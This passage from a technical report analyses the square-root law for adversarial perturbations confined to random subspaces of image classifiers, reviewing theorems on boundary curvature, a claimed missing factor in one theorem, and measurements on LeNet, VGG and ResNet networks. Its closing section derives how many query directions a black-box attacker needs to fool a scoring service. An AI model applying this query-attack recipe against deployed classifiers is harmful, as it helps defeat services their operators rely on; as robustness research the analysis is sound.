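For a random subspace, a² is close to m/d, so a typical random subspace misses the ball unless m/d exceeds about 2‖r*‖/R. If it misses, no budget is large enough to reach the ball. The curvature here is κ = 1/R, so the requirement is κ‖r*‖ ≤ m/(2d). This is the condition in Theorem 2 with 0.5 in place of 0.2/ζ2.

When R = 100‖r*‖ and d = 150,528, an unrestricted attacker can reach the ball with a perturbation of length ‖r*‖, but an attacker confined to a random subspace needs about 2,970 dimensions to reach it. Almost every random subspace misses the ball if it has 10% fewer dimensions and hits it if it has 10% more.

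For an input outside a ball, the perturbation is 13% longer than for a flat boundary at κ‖r*‖ = 0.2m/d, well within the 45% that Theorem 2 allows. It is twice as long when the line only grazes the ball. With any more curvature, the line misses the ball and no perturbation along it reaches the boundary. For an input inside a ball, the boundary bends the other way and every line eventually crosses it. The perturbation is then shorter than for a flat boundary, and never longer than about √(2R‖r*‖).

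For d = 150,528, the table gives the radius that Theorem 2 requires at δ = 0.05 and the radius at which half of all random subspaces hit a ball-shaped target, both in multiples of ‖r*‖.

| m | Radius required by Theorem 2 | Radius at which half of random subspaces hit the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820,000,000 | 660,000 |
| 10 | 370,000 | 32,000 |
| 100 | 11,400 | 3,000 |
| 1,505 | 550 | 200 |

At GoogLeNet's average distance to the boundary, a radius of 550‖r*‖ is about one image length, which is at least conceivable for a real boundary. At m = 1 the required radius is about 1.6 million image lengths, so the theorem is almost uninformative about purely random noise on images. Accepting more failures doesn't help much. At δ = 0.1, where the guarantee has fallen to 60%, the radius is still 200 million times ‖r*‖. Most of the gap between the two columns at m = 1 comes from ζ2. It is about 1,090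 there because it has to cover directions nearly parallel to the boundary.

### Boundaries that bend in only a few directions

The ball is an extreme case because its boundary curves in every direction. Suppose instead that the classifier depends on the input only through its projection onto a k-dimensional subspace U, with k much smaller than m. The boundary may have any shape within U.

A perturbation in S then matters only through its projection onto U. If S is random, the perturbations in S of length up to ρ project onto a region of U that is nearly a ball. Its radius in every direction is ρ√(m/d) to within a relative error of about √(k/m), which is about 8% when k = 10 and m = 1,505. An attacker in S can therefore do roughly what an unrestricted attacker could do with perturbations shorter by a factor of √(m/d), so the square-root law follows for any κ.

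The condition in Theorem 2 is therefore sufficient but far from necessary. A boundary can violate it badly and still follow the law if it bends strongly in only a few directions. This argument requires m to be much larger than k, so it does not cover m = 1.

### Does anyone know the curvature of a real boundary?

Fawzi and colleagues presented the theorem at the 2016 NIPS conference, where one reviewer asked, "how do we know the curvature of decision boundaries for general classifiers?" Another objected that the assumption fails when the boundary is discontinuous. The first question is hard to answer because κ depends on the worst point of the whole boundary. Fawzi and colleagues called κ difficult to approximate in high dimensions and examined two-dimensional sections of the boundary instead.

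For many networks, κ is infinite. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, makes a network linear on each of many pieces. Its boundary therefore consists of flat facets that meet at creases, and no ball fits into a crease. The same is true of decision trees, which the first reviewer suggested as a further test case. Theorem 2 does not apply to such classifiers, however slight the creases are.

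Smoother networks also seem to fail the condition. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, stopping at 50 directions. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine rival boundaries, so an exact search would find at most nine directions.

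The later directions were nearly as effective as the first. Perturbations of length 0.25 cut the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth. The median length needed to cause a misclassification was between 0.1 and 0.25 for both directions, so the medians differ by a factor of less than 2.5.

These figures limit the size of the balls. Suppose a perturbation of length c‖r*‖ at right angles to r* leads to the same class as r*. The near ball cannot contain the perturbed input, so by Pythagoras its radius is at most (c² + 1)‖r*‖/2. For c = 2.5 this bound is 3.6‖r*‖, but Theorem 2 requires a radius of at least 5‖r*‖ even when m = d. With 50 directions and only nine other classes, many directions must share a class, so this network very probably violates the condition for every m.

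However, an optimiser chose those directions, and a random subspace contains only a small part of each. Paiton and colleagues also measured local curvature, or how sharply the boundary bends at a given point, and found it notably smaller within random subspaces than within the span of the chosen directions. When a boundary bends strongly in chosen directions but is nearly flat in random ones, the law can hold even though the theorem's condition fails. Local curvature also depends on training. Both Paiton and colleagues and *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) report flatter boundaries in networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

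### Roughly flat boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* replaces curvature with a condition that allows creases. Let x* be the boundary point nearest to the input, and consider the two planes parallel to the tangent plane at x* and a distance γ‖r*‖ from it, one on each side. The classifier is (γ, η)-locally approximately flat at the input if, within a distance η of the input, every point on the input's side of the nearer plane has the same label as the input and every point beyond the farther plane has a different one. The boundary can have any shape between the planes.

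If γ = 0, the boundary is exactly flat within the distance η, and if η is also infinite, the classifier is linear. The condition concerns only the neighbourhoods of actual inputs, whereas κ depends on the whole boundary. The plane in the condition can be any plane through x* and need not be tangent to the boundary.

Under this condition, the earlier theorem for random noise holds with the gradient at x* in place of the weight vector w, the lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ, and the upper bound multiplied by 1 + γ. The boundary must stay roughly flat as far out as the noise reaches, so for Euclidean noise η must be a constant times √d‖r*‖. Gaussian noise needs a slightly larger η because its length has no upper limit and most draws must stay inside the ball.

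The paper treats noise drawn at random and does not discuss a search within a subspace, but the step is short. Let a be the alignment of S with the direction perpendicular to the planes. Inside S, the nearer plane is (1 − γ)‖r*‖/a away and the farther one (1 + γ)‖r*‖/a. The label cannot change before the first and must have changed after the second, so

(1 − γ)‖r*‖/a ≤ ‖r*(S)‖ ≤ (1 + γ)‖r*‖/a,

as long as η is at least (1 + γ)‖r*‖/a. For a random subspace this is the square-root law with an error of γ, and η needs to be only about √(d/m)‖r*‖.

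A boundary that satisfies Theorem 2's condition is roughly flat in this sense. When κ‖r*‖ = 0.2m/d, the bend within the required distance gives a γ of about 0.13, which matches the 13% found for the ball-shaped target.

Taken literally, the condition fails for the CIFAR-10 network above. Moving at right angles to r* brings the input no closer to either plane, so the label should not change within the distance η, but Paiton and colleagues found such changes close by. The 2018 paper partly anticipates this, noting that its results still hold if the condition is true only with high probability. That is enough for random noise, which rarely lands in a small exceptional region.

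A search is different because it looks for exceptions. The upper bound on ‖r*(S)‖ remains safe, since it needs only one point beyond the farther plane to have the expected label. But the lower bound fails if even one point of S closer than the nearer plane has a different label, however rare such points are. The claim that attacks in random subspaces succeed is therefore better supported than the claim that they need perturbations as long as the law predicts.

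### Fooling rates over a dataset

An attacker with a fixed budget ε wants to know how many inputs it is enough for. Dohmatob and colleagues study this question for two classes. They define the fooling rate of a subspace S as the share of inputs from the positive class that a perturbation in S of length at most ε can move into the negative class:

FR(S; ε) = P(‖r*(S)‖ ≤ ε, given that f(X) > 0).

Here X is an input drawn at random from the data. All the probabilities below likewise refer to inputs from the positive class.

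A subspace can be effective for attacks across a dataset only if it aligns reasonably well with the gradients at most inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if its alignment with the gradient at X is at least α with probability at least 1 − δ. If the subspace is random, the probability is over the draws of both X and the subspace. Their Lemma 1 applies the earlier bound on a random subspace's alignment with one fixed vector to the gradient at each input. For d = 150,528, a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions is therefore (0.093, 0.05)-viable.

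The results use the margin M(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which is the distance from x to the boundary if f is linear and an estimate of it otherwise. For a linear classifier, the fooling rate is exactly P(M(X) ≤ aε).

For curved boundaries the proof follows the score along a straight path. Let Λ bound how fast the gradient changes, so that ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ Λ‖x′ − x‖. Starting from x, move a distance s against the projection of the gradient onto S, and let p be the length of that projection. The score afterwards is at most

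f(x) − ps + Λs²/2.

This quadratic reaches zero only if f(x) ≤ p²/(2Λ), and then does so at some s no larger than 2f(x)/p, which is twice the distance for a linear f. Theorem 3 collects these conditions over the dataset. The average fooling rate of an (α, δ)-viable subspace is at least

P(M(X) ≤ min{αε/2, α²‖∇f(X)‖/(2Λ)}) − δ.

If all but a share ω of inputs have a gradient of length at least β, and ε is at most αβ/Λ, the bound simplifies to P(M(X) ≤ αε/2) − δ − ω. For example, suppose 90% of inputs have a margin of at most 1, ω = 0, and Λ is small enough to satisfy the condition on ε. With α = 0.093 and δ = 0.05, a budget of ε = 21.5 then guarantees an average fooling rate of at least 85%. For a linear classifier, half that budget is enough for the same guarantee.

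Dohmatob and colleagues use a ball as the target region to show that the limit on ε cannot be dropped in general. With f(x) = (‖x‖² − R²)/2, the quadratic is exact, and f(x) ≤ p²/(2Λ) is the condition for a line in S to hit the ball. Once ε reaches the limit, increasing it further may not help.

### The missing factor in Theorem 5

In a ReLU network the gradient jumps from one linear piece to the next, so Λ is infinite. Theorem 5 assumes instead that the gradient changes by at most θ within some distance D of each input. As printed in the main text, it states that for ε up to D the average fooling rate is at least

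P(M(X) ≤ ᾱε, given that ‖∇f(X)‖ ≥ β) − δ − ω, with ᾱ = 1 − θ/(αβ).

This cannot be right, because a linear classifier has θ = 0 and therefore ᾱ = 1 for every viable subspace. Apart from the small loss δ, a random subspace would then be as useful to the attacker as the whole input space, which contradicts the exact fooling rate P(M(X) ≤ aε).

The proof in the appendix shows what is missing. Along the same path as before, the score is now at most f(x) − (p − θ)s, so it reaches zero by s = f(x)/(p − θ). With p = a‖∇f(x)‖, this distance is M(x) divided by a − θ/‖∇f(x)‖. The correct constant is therefore

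ᾱ = α − θ/β = α(1 − θ/(αβ)),

and the printed version lacks the factor α. Dohmatob and colleagues check that their bound is tight with the line spanned by w, for which α = 1 and the two versions agree. For a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions the printed constant is too large by a factor of about 11, and for one of ten dimensions by more than 100.

Their corollary for ReLU networks with random intermediate weights does not depend on the mistake, because it assumes α stays above a fixed constant as d grows. Random subspaces meet that assumption only if m is a fixed fraction of d, so the corollary does not cover very low-dimensional subspaces.

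The corrected theorem's assumption is demanding. The bound is useful only if θ/β is below α, so the gradient may change by no more than a fraction α of its length over a path of length about ‖r*‖/α. That is a relative change of about α²/‖r*‖, or m/(d‖r*‖), per unit of distance, which is the order of curvature that Theorem 2 permits. Theorem 3 leads to the same order, so the curvature that all three theorems allow shrinks in proportion to m/d.

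Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have relaxed this requirement for random subspaces. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) relates the geometry of the boundary to the best error rates a classifier can achieve under attack, but leaves more general sets of allowed perturbations to future work.

### An upper bound, and one subspace for many inputs

The lower bounds give a minimum for the fooling rate, the fraction of inputs an attacker can fool. Theorem 4 gives an upper bound when f is convex, which makes the target region convex too, like a half-space or a ball. A convex function never falls below its linear approximation, so the score cannot drop faster than the gradient at x predicts. If the alignment is at most α′ at every input in the positive class, the fooling rate is therefore at most P(M(X) ≤ α′ε).

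The "at every input" requirement is a problem for random subspaces because, if gradients point in all directions, as they do around a ball, some lie inside S and α′ is 1. But the proof treats each input separately, so one can exclude the inputs with unusually high alignment and add their share to the bound. For a random subspace and a convex f, the upper and lower bounds then differ by a factor of about two in the budget, plus small losses.

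The lower bounds are averages over random draws of the subspace, but an attacker may want to draw one subspace and use it for every input. With δ = 0.05, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of a draw aligning poorly with more than a quarter of the inputs is at most 20%. In a linear classifier, every input has the same gradient, so a draw is either good for all inputs or bad for all of them. When the gradients differ widely, nearly every draw fails on a similar small share of the inputs.

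For large d, Dohmatob and colleagues start from randomly initialised networks, where the margin is about 1/√d of the length of the input. For d = 150,528, that is 0.26%, close to the average perturbations that DeepFool found for trained image networks. A random subspace with only about √d dimensions, or 388, then contains label-changing perturbations about 20 times longer than the margin, or about 5% of the length of the image, if the boundary is flat enough that far out.

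## Measurements on trained networks

The theorems' conditions are hard to check on a real network, and some networks clearly violate them, so experiments are needed to test whether the square-root law holds in practice. In the main experiments on image classifiers, the average length of semi-random noise was within about 10% of the law's prediction for subspaces with as few as 1% of the input dimensions.

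### Perturbation lengths in random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues measured LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger convolutional networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For each network and each value of m/d they took 1,000 images, drew a fresh random subspace for every image, and computed

β = √(m/d) × the average of ‖r*(S)‖ / ‖r*‖.

If the law were exact, β would be 1. They found both perturbations with a method similar to DeepFool.

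The table shows β and its standard deviation. The columns headed "flat" show the values a two-class linear classifier would give, calculated from the exact distribution of the alignment a. These values are not from the paper.

| m/d | LeNet, MNIST | Flat, d = 784 | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Flat, d = 3,072 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet | Flat, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.04 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.003 |
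| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.01 ± 0.10 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.16 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.01 ± 0.08 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.07 ± 0.24 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.02 ± 0.11 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.33 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.14 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

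With a flat boundary each image contributes √(m/d)/a to the average. The mean and mean square of this quantity are

mean = √(m/d) · Γ((m−1)/2) Γ(d/2) / [Γ(m/2) Γ((d−1)/2)],

mean square = m(d−2) / [d(m−2)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is slightly above 1 because a poor alignment lengthens the perturbation by more than an equally unusual good one shortens it.

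The ± figures must describe the spread from image to image. The uncertainty of an average over 1,000 images would be about 30 times smaller, or roughly 0.01 for the most variable entry.

### Chance, curvature or the solver?

On MNIST, 1% of the input dimension is only about 8 directions, so results vary a great deal between random subspaces. A flat boundary would produce a spread of 0.33 at this dimension, and Fawzi and colleagues measured 0.34. Nearly all of the variation therefore comes from how well each random subspace aligns with the boundary, and it is not evidence that the network is irregular.

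The MNIST average of 1.05 is below the prediction of 1.11 for a flat boundary, and the gap is several times larger than the sampling error. One likely reason is that MNIST has more than two classes. A search in S stops at the first boundary it reaches, so additional classes can only lower the ratio for a linear classifier. If the boundaries with the other nine classes were all equally distant and mutually perpendicular, the average would fall to about 0.75, so this effect could be large enough to explain the measured value.

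Chance accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the ImageNet results. With 1,505 directions, it would produce a spread of only 0.02 around an average of 1.00, but the measured spreads are three to four times larger. The measured averages are also 4% higher than chance would produce, a difference of about 15 to 20 times the sampling error. Rival classes cannot explain this excess, because they lower the average (by about 5% at most, for 999 equally distant and perpendicular boundaries).

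CIFAR-10 falls in between. Chance accounts for about half of the variance at m/d = 1/100, but the average is 0.07 higher than a flat boundary would give.

Curvature could explain the excess. If the boundary bends away from the input with an average curvature of κ̄ along random directions, the perturbation grows by a fraction of roughly κ̄‖r*‖d/(2m). The excess should therefore be about six times larger at m/d = 1/100 than at 1/16. The CIFAR-10 figures are compatible with this, allowing for rounding, and suggest an average radius of curvature of around 750‖r*‖. The ImageNet figures are not compatible with it, because their excess rises from 0.02 to 0.04, which is at most a threefold increase allowing for rounding.

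The ImageNet pattern could come from a decision boundary that curves near the input and flattens farther away, or from a solver that does slightly worse when confined to a subspace. DeepFool's steps are exact for a linear classifier in either case, but in a subspace with 1% of the dimensions they are about ten times longer, so the linear approximation has to hold over a much greater distance. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

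The solver's lengths are only upper estimates of ‖r*‖ and ‖r*(S)‖. Errors of the same relative size cancel in β, but unequal errors can raise or lower it. The experiment shows that label-changing perturbations of about the predicted length exist, but it is much weaker evidence that no shorter ones do.

The standard deviation limits how many images can be far from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of values lie more than ten standard deviations from the mean. For VGG-19 at m/d = 1/100, at most 1% of the sampled images therefore needed a perturbation longer than about 18‖r*‖, compared with the 10‖r*‖ that the law predicts.

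The limited range of m is a more serious gap. The smallest random subspace in the ImageNet measurements had about 1,505 dimensions, and an attacker may want to use only 10 or 100. A search with 100 directions ends about 39‖r*‖ from the input, nearly four times as far as any of these measurements reached. β also does not cover a single random direction, where its expected value would be infinite for a flat boundary with two classes.

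### Slices through the boundary

Fawzi and colleagues attributed the law's accuracy to the low curvature of the decision boundaries. To support this, they took one random test image for each of three classifiers and plotted the boundary in the plane spanned by r* and the shortest label-changing perturbation along a random direction. The curves were nearly straight except where the boundaries of different rival classes met, which Corollary 1 allows.

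For one of the classifiers, they estimated the curvature of the plotted curves and found that it would satisfy the corollary's condition even at m/d = 1/1,000, which requires a radius of more than 5,000‖r*‖. A boundary with that radius in every direction would lengthen the perturbation at m/d = 1/100 by at most 1%, which is less than the excess measured on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This comparison is weak because it sets one image against an average over 1,000.

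The slices also measure something different from κ, as the paper acknowledges. At each point, a smooth boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. A slice along a random direction shows roughly their average. If the boundary bent sharply in 50 of these directions and were flat in the rest, a random slice for d = 150,528 would typically show about 1/3,000 of the curvature in those 50 directions, and the boundary would look flat.

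The square-root law holds even if the decision boundary bends sharply in a few directions, so the slices help explain why β is close to 1, although they do not show that the networks meet the condition of Theorem 2.

The paper's last demonstration hides a message in a photograph. Here S is the span of about 660 copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", each shifted and scaled at random. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this makes d/m about 228. The search finds how strongly to add or subtract each copy. The resulting image looked identical to the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

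For a random subspace, the law would predict a perturbation about 15 times longer than the unrestricted one, but a span of printed words is not random, since all of its directions share the shapes of letters. Fawzi and colleagues note this in a footnote and suggest that the law may hold approximately for subspaces with statistics similar to those of random ones. A single successful image is consistent with that suggestion but is only weak evidence for it.

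### Success rates at a fixed budget

Godfrey and colleagues fixed a perturbation budget ε and a subspace dimension m, then counted how many images an attack could make the network misclassify. If restricting the attack to m dimensions increases the required perturbation by a factor of √(d/m) for every image, the restricted attack with budget ε should succeed as often as an unrestricted attack with budget ε√(m/d). For other ℓp norms, the factor √(m/d) becomes (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

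The attack was projected gradient descent, a standard method with full access to the network. Each step moves the perturbation in the direction that most increases the network's error, scales it back if it exceeds the size limit, and clips pixel values that leave the permitted range. The attack ran for 16 steps inside the subspace, with a new subspace for each image.

The step size was crucial because, with some standard choices, the perturbation never grew as long as the budget allowed, which would have made the networks look more robust than they were. The experiments therefore used twice the step size obtained by treating the steps as a random walk, whose length grows as the square root of the number of steps. When the budget limited Euclidean length, each step was half the budget.

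They tested three networks:

- a small convolutional network on MNIST, with about 99% accuracy;
- ResNet9 on CIFAR-10, with about 92% accuracy;
- ResNet50 on ImageNet, with about 73% accuracy.

The first two tests used the whole validation set and 32 values each of ε and m. The ImageNet test used 10,000 images and eight values of each. Every misclassified image counted as a success, including those the network got wrong without any perturbation, so the ImageNet curves start at about 27% for a budget of zero.

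Before rescaling, the curves of success against budget ε were far apart, with smaller subspaces requiring larger budgets. After each budget was multiplied by √(m/d) for Euclidean length, or by m/d for the largest change to any coordinate, the curves for all subspace dimensions m nearly coincided on all three datasets. Success therefore depended on the single quantity ε(m/d)^(1/q) instead of on ε and m separately.

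This result complements the measurements of β by covering a residual network, an architecture with shortcut connections that was newer than the VGG networks, and by testing the success rate across whole datasets. But the comparison is visual, so a small discrepancy is easy to miss. On the logarithmic axis of one of the MNIST plots, a 10% error in the required budget would shift a curve by only 4% of the distance between successive powers of ten. The CIFAR-10 excess in β would be barely visible at that scale.

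Most of the subspaces were spans of randomly chosen pixel coordinates, not the uniformly random subspaces of the square-root law. Godfrey and colleagues also drew subspaces uniformly, but only for MNIST and Euclidean length, and the results were similar. A random set of coordinates behaves like a uniformly random subspace if the gradient is spread over many pixels, so the agreement on ImageNet suggests that ResNet50's gradients are spread widely enough. The ImageNet results are still indirect evidence about uniformly random subspaces on that network.

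### The drop below 10% of the dimensions

Godfrey and colleagues report that the success rate dropped significantly only when the attacker controlled fewer than about 10% of the dimensions. Their rescaling suggests that this figure is not a safety threshold. In the ImageNet test that limits the largest change to any coordinate, an attacker who controls 10% of the coordinates does about as well as one who controls all of them but has a tenth of the budget. The success rate stays high as long as that smaller budget is enough to make the network misclassify most images.

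The share of coordinates at which attack success drops therefore depends on the budget and the norm. If unrestricted perturbations need a budget of 1 and the attacker has 10, success should hold up until the share falls to about 10% when the budget limits the largest change to any coordinate, or about 1% when it limits Euclidean length. A larger budget lowers both thresholds.

### Trouble with the ℓ_1 norm

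When the budget limits the total change over all pixels (p = 1), the simple formula predicts that the subspace dimension makes no difference. On MNIST, the curves approached a common limit when the attacker controlled a substantial share of the coordinates, but they separated for the smallest subspaces, where the attacker needed a larger budget.

The rough correction based on the maximum of a set of normal draws brought the curves for the smallest subspaces into better agreement. It overcorrected for somewhat larger subspaces, pushing their curves past the curve for the unrestricted attack.

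For p = 1, the success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest budgets, which cannot happen with an ideal attack because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues suspected their optimiser, so they tried a step that changes only the most influential coordinate, which is the best move against a linear classifier. It did about as well as the original step at small budgets, performed poorly at large ones, and failed on ImageNet. Sixteen steps of this kind can change at most 16 of 150,528 coordinates, so the search may have explored too little. The results for p = 1 are therefore poor evidence for or against the theory.

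Imperfect optimisation also affects the results for the other norms, though less visibly. A success rate measured with 16 steps is a lower bound on that of the best attack. Even if the curves coincide, they could all be too low by a similar amount.

### Checking a lower bound on the fooling rate

Dohmatob and colleagues compared the fooling rates of random subspaces with their theoretical lower bound. They used three small two-class classifiers with 784-dimensional inputs. Two were ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of 100 units, and both received synthetic Gaussian data. One of these kept its random initial weights, and the other had only its output layer trained. The third classifier was a fully trained LeNet that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s.

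The experiments used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. They restricted the perturbations to random subspaces of several dimensions. Over five runs of each experiment, the measured fooling rates always exceeded the bound.

A simple attack is adequate here because the fooling rate is defined by the best possible attack. If a single gradient step exceeds the lower bound, the best attack must too. But this means the test can only support the lower bound. The results would still exceed it if random subspaces were far more dangerous than the square-root law implies, and they do not measure the length of the shortest perturbation. Two of the three networks were also close to the random networks for which the theory was designed, so the LeNet result is the most relevant to trained classifiers.

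### Random noise on VGG-19

The measurements so far all come from searching a subspace for adversarial perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* tests noise drawn at random, which meets the decision boundary much farther from the input.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi began with a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 MNIST images and a range of norms, they increased the size of the noise until 1.5% of draws changed the label. They then fitted one constant, 0.72, in the formula

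noise size ≈ 0.72 · √d · [Γ((2p−1)/(2p−2)) / √π]^(1−1/p) · ‖r*_p‖_p,

where r*_p is the smallest worst-case perturbation in the ℓ_p norm. The bracket comes from treating the weight vector as a random direction. For p = 2 the formula gives 0.51√d‖r*‖. The exact value for a flat boundary with two classes is 0.46√d‖r*‖, so the fitted constant is reasonable.

With the constant fitted on the linear MNIST classifier, the formula predicted the measured noise tolerance of VGG-19 well on 200 ImageNet images, for every norm tested. The worst-case perturbations were estimated with DeepFool. The input dimension d was about 150,000, compared with 784 for MNIST, which raised √d from 28 to 388.

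At p = 2 the predicted noise is about 200 times longer than ‖r*‖, so the test supports the flat-boundary picture at distances about 20 times those reached by the searches at m/d = 1/100. This provides some evidence for subspaces of 10 or 100 dimensions, where the expected distances of 123‖r*‖ and 39‖r*‖ lie between the two sets of measurements. The evidence is incomplete because a search can exploit exceptions to the flat-boundary picture that random noise would rarely reveal.

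### Rounding pixel values

The same formula predicts how coarsely one can round an image before its label changes. Rounding every pixel value to the nearest of a few allowed levels introduces an error of at most half the gap between levels. If these errors behave like independent uniform noise, the case p = ∞ applies, and the number of levels needed is about

255 / (0.81 √d ‖r*_∞‖_∞).

For an image of 150,528 values whose label an attacker could change by altering every value by 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the formula gives about eight levels, or 3 bits per value. The levels are then roughly 32 apart, so rounding could shift each value by up to 16 without changing the label, even though an attacker needs to shift each value by only 0.1.

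For 8,000 ImageNet images and VGG-19, this prediction approximated the number of bits needed well, and most images kept their label at around 3 bits. The test was fairly demanding because real rounding errors depend on the image. The rounding procedure also used unevenly spaced levels and dithering, which scatters the errors to make the result look better, and the formula assumes neither.

### Noise confined to bright pixels

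In the last experiment, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi added Gaussian noise only to pixels that were almost white, with more noise on brighter ones. They kept the total variance the same for all images, so images with fewer such pixels received stronger noise on each one.

If the gradient has no special relation to the bright pixels, the distribution of the noise should not matter. For a failure rate of 15%, the tolerable noise in theory is between ½√d‖r*‖ and 2√d‖r*‖. For a flat boundary with two classes, the exact value would be 0.96√d‖r*‖.

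On 30,000 ImageNet images, the amount of noise VGG-19 tolerated was mostly within the range. The exceptions were images with many white pixels, for which it sometimes exceeded the upper limit. White pixels often belong to the background, so *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* suggests that their position is related to the direction of the boundary. If the classifier's output depends little on the background, noise there has less effect than noise in a random direction.

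This is one of the few cases in which the measurements depart from the theory for an identifiable reason. The random-direction assumption failed because the noise depended on the content of the image. A uniformly random subspace avoids that problem because its orientation is independent of both the image and the network. The range in this test also spans a factor of four, so a result inside it supports the theory less strongly than a β within a few per cent of 1.

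### Newer networks and other kinds of input

All the direct measurements of β come from convolutional networks that were already in use by 2016. Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Searches of the preprint literature up to 2026 found no test of the square-root law on a vision transformer, or on inputs other than images, such as sound or text.

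The closest evidence on networks trained to resist adversarial examples comes from Paiton and colleagues, who measured curvature in both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks had less curvature, but the difference was smaller in random subspaces than in subspaces chosen by an optimiser. They did not measure how the shortest perturbation in a random subspace depends on m.

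The deviation of β from the flat prediction depends on the product of the boundary's curvature and its distance ‖r*‖. A flatter boundary should bring β closer to the prediction at a fixed distance, but ‖r*‖ is larger for adversarially trained networks. A boundary with half the curvature at twice the distance would deviate by just as much, so only a direct measurement could show whether β is closer to the flat prediction for these networks.

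The CIFAR-10 excess in the table (β = 1.10) agrees in direction with the curvature results. For ordinarily trained networks, Paiton and colleagues found that the average of the principal curvatures near adversarial examples tended to be negative, which in their convention means that the boundary bends away from the image. The perturbation required in a random subspace depends on roughly this average, so it is longer when the boundary bends away. However, the networks were different and the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

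Random directions within the chosen subspaces were also sampled to find where the label changed. For the ordinarily trained network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces reached the decision boundary before a pixel left its permitted range. The definition of r*(S) does not restrict pixel values, so even an accurate value of β can understate how hard it is to produce a valid image that changes the label, especially when m is small and the perturbation is long.

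*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied the input dimension itself, using image datasets at resolutions from 64 to 400, and found that adversarial examples consistently became easier to craft as the resolution increased. On a dataset of food images, the mean squared change per pixel needed to alter the label fell from 0.000315 to 0.0000566, so the typical change to a pixel shrank by a factor of about 2.4.

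Over the same range, the number of pixels grew by a factor of 39. The Euclidean length of the perturbation therefore rose by a factor of about 2.6, even though the change became less visible. This experiment measures how ‖r*‖ varies with d when the attacker can change every pixel. The square-root law takes ‖r*‖ as given and predicts how much larger the perturbation must be when it is confined to m dimensions, so the finding neither confirms nor contradicts it.

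## From perturbation size to the number of search directions

An attacker who can only send queries can still carry out the search described by the square-root law. On a flat boundary, the best perturbation inside a random subspace depends only on the slopes of the score along that subspace, which the attacker can measure with finite differences. If the perturbation may have length up to c‖r*‖, about d/c² random directions are enough. Fawzi and colleagues cover only the length of the perturbation. The number of directions and all calculations below without a cited source were derived for this report.

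### Slopes along random directions

Take two classes and a flat boundary, so that the score f has the same gradient g everywhere. The attacker draws m random directions and converts them into perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, v_m that span the same subspace S, which takes some linear algebra but no queries. A finite difference along each v_i gives the slope s_i = g·v_i. The sum

s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_m v_m = P_S g

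is the projection of the gradient onto S, and its cosine with g is the alignment a, which is about √(m/d). Walking against this vector brings the input to the boundary after a distance of ‖r*‖/a. That fits within a budget of c‖r*‖ if a is at least 1/c, so

**m ≈ d/c²**.

With exactly this many directions, the attack succeeds in about half of all draws, because a varies around √(m/d). The table shows the counts for d = 150,528.

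| Budget ratio c | Directions for a 50% chance (d/c²) | Directions for a 95% chance | d/c² as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,505 | about 1,600 | 1% |
| 20 | 376 | about 420 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 60 | about 80 | 0.04% |

An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance cannot improve on this count by choosing directions more cleverly. After measuring m slopes, the attacker knows the part of g inside S, and the rest is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to S. Adding a guess about the rest lengthens the perturbation without improving the expected score. The same symmetry holds after every measurement, so choosing later directions based on earlier slopes does not help either. To do better, the attacker needs outside information, such as the gradient of a similar network.

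The attacker also doesn't need to know how the service computes its scores. With two classes, the gradient of any smooth increasing function of f points in the same direction as the gradient of f, so a probability works as well as a raw score. With more classes, each query that returns all the scores gives the slope for every rival class, and the attacker can move toward whichever boundary is nearest in S.

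### A fixed budget per pixel value

Attackers usually fix how visible a change may be, without knowing ‖r*‖. Let τ be the largest allowed root mean square change per pixel value, so that ε = τ√d. The budget ratio is then c = τ√d/‖r*‖, and substituting it into d/c² gives

m ≈ (‖r*‖/τ)².

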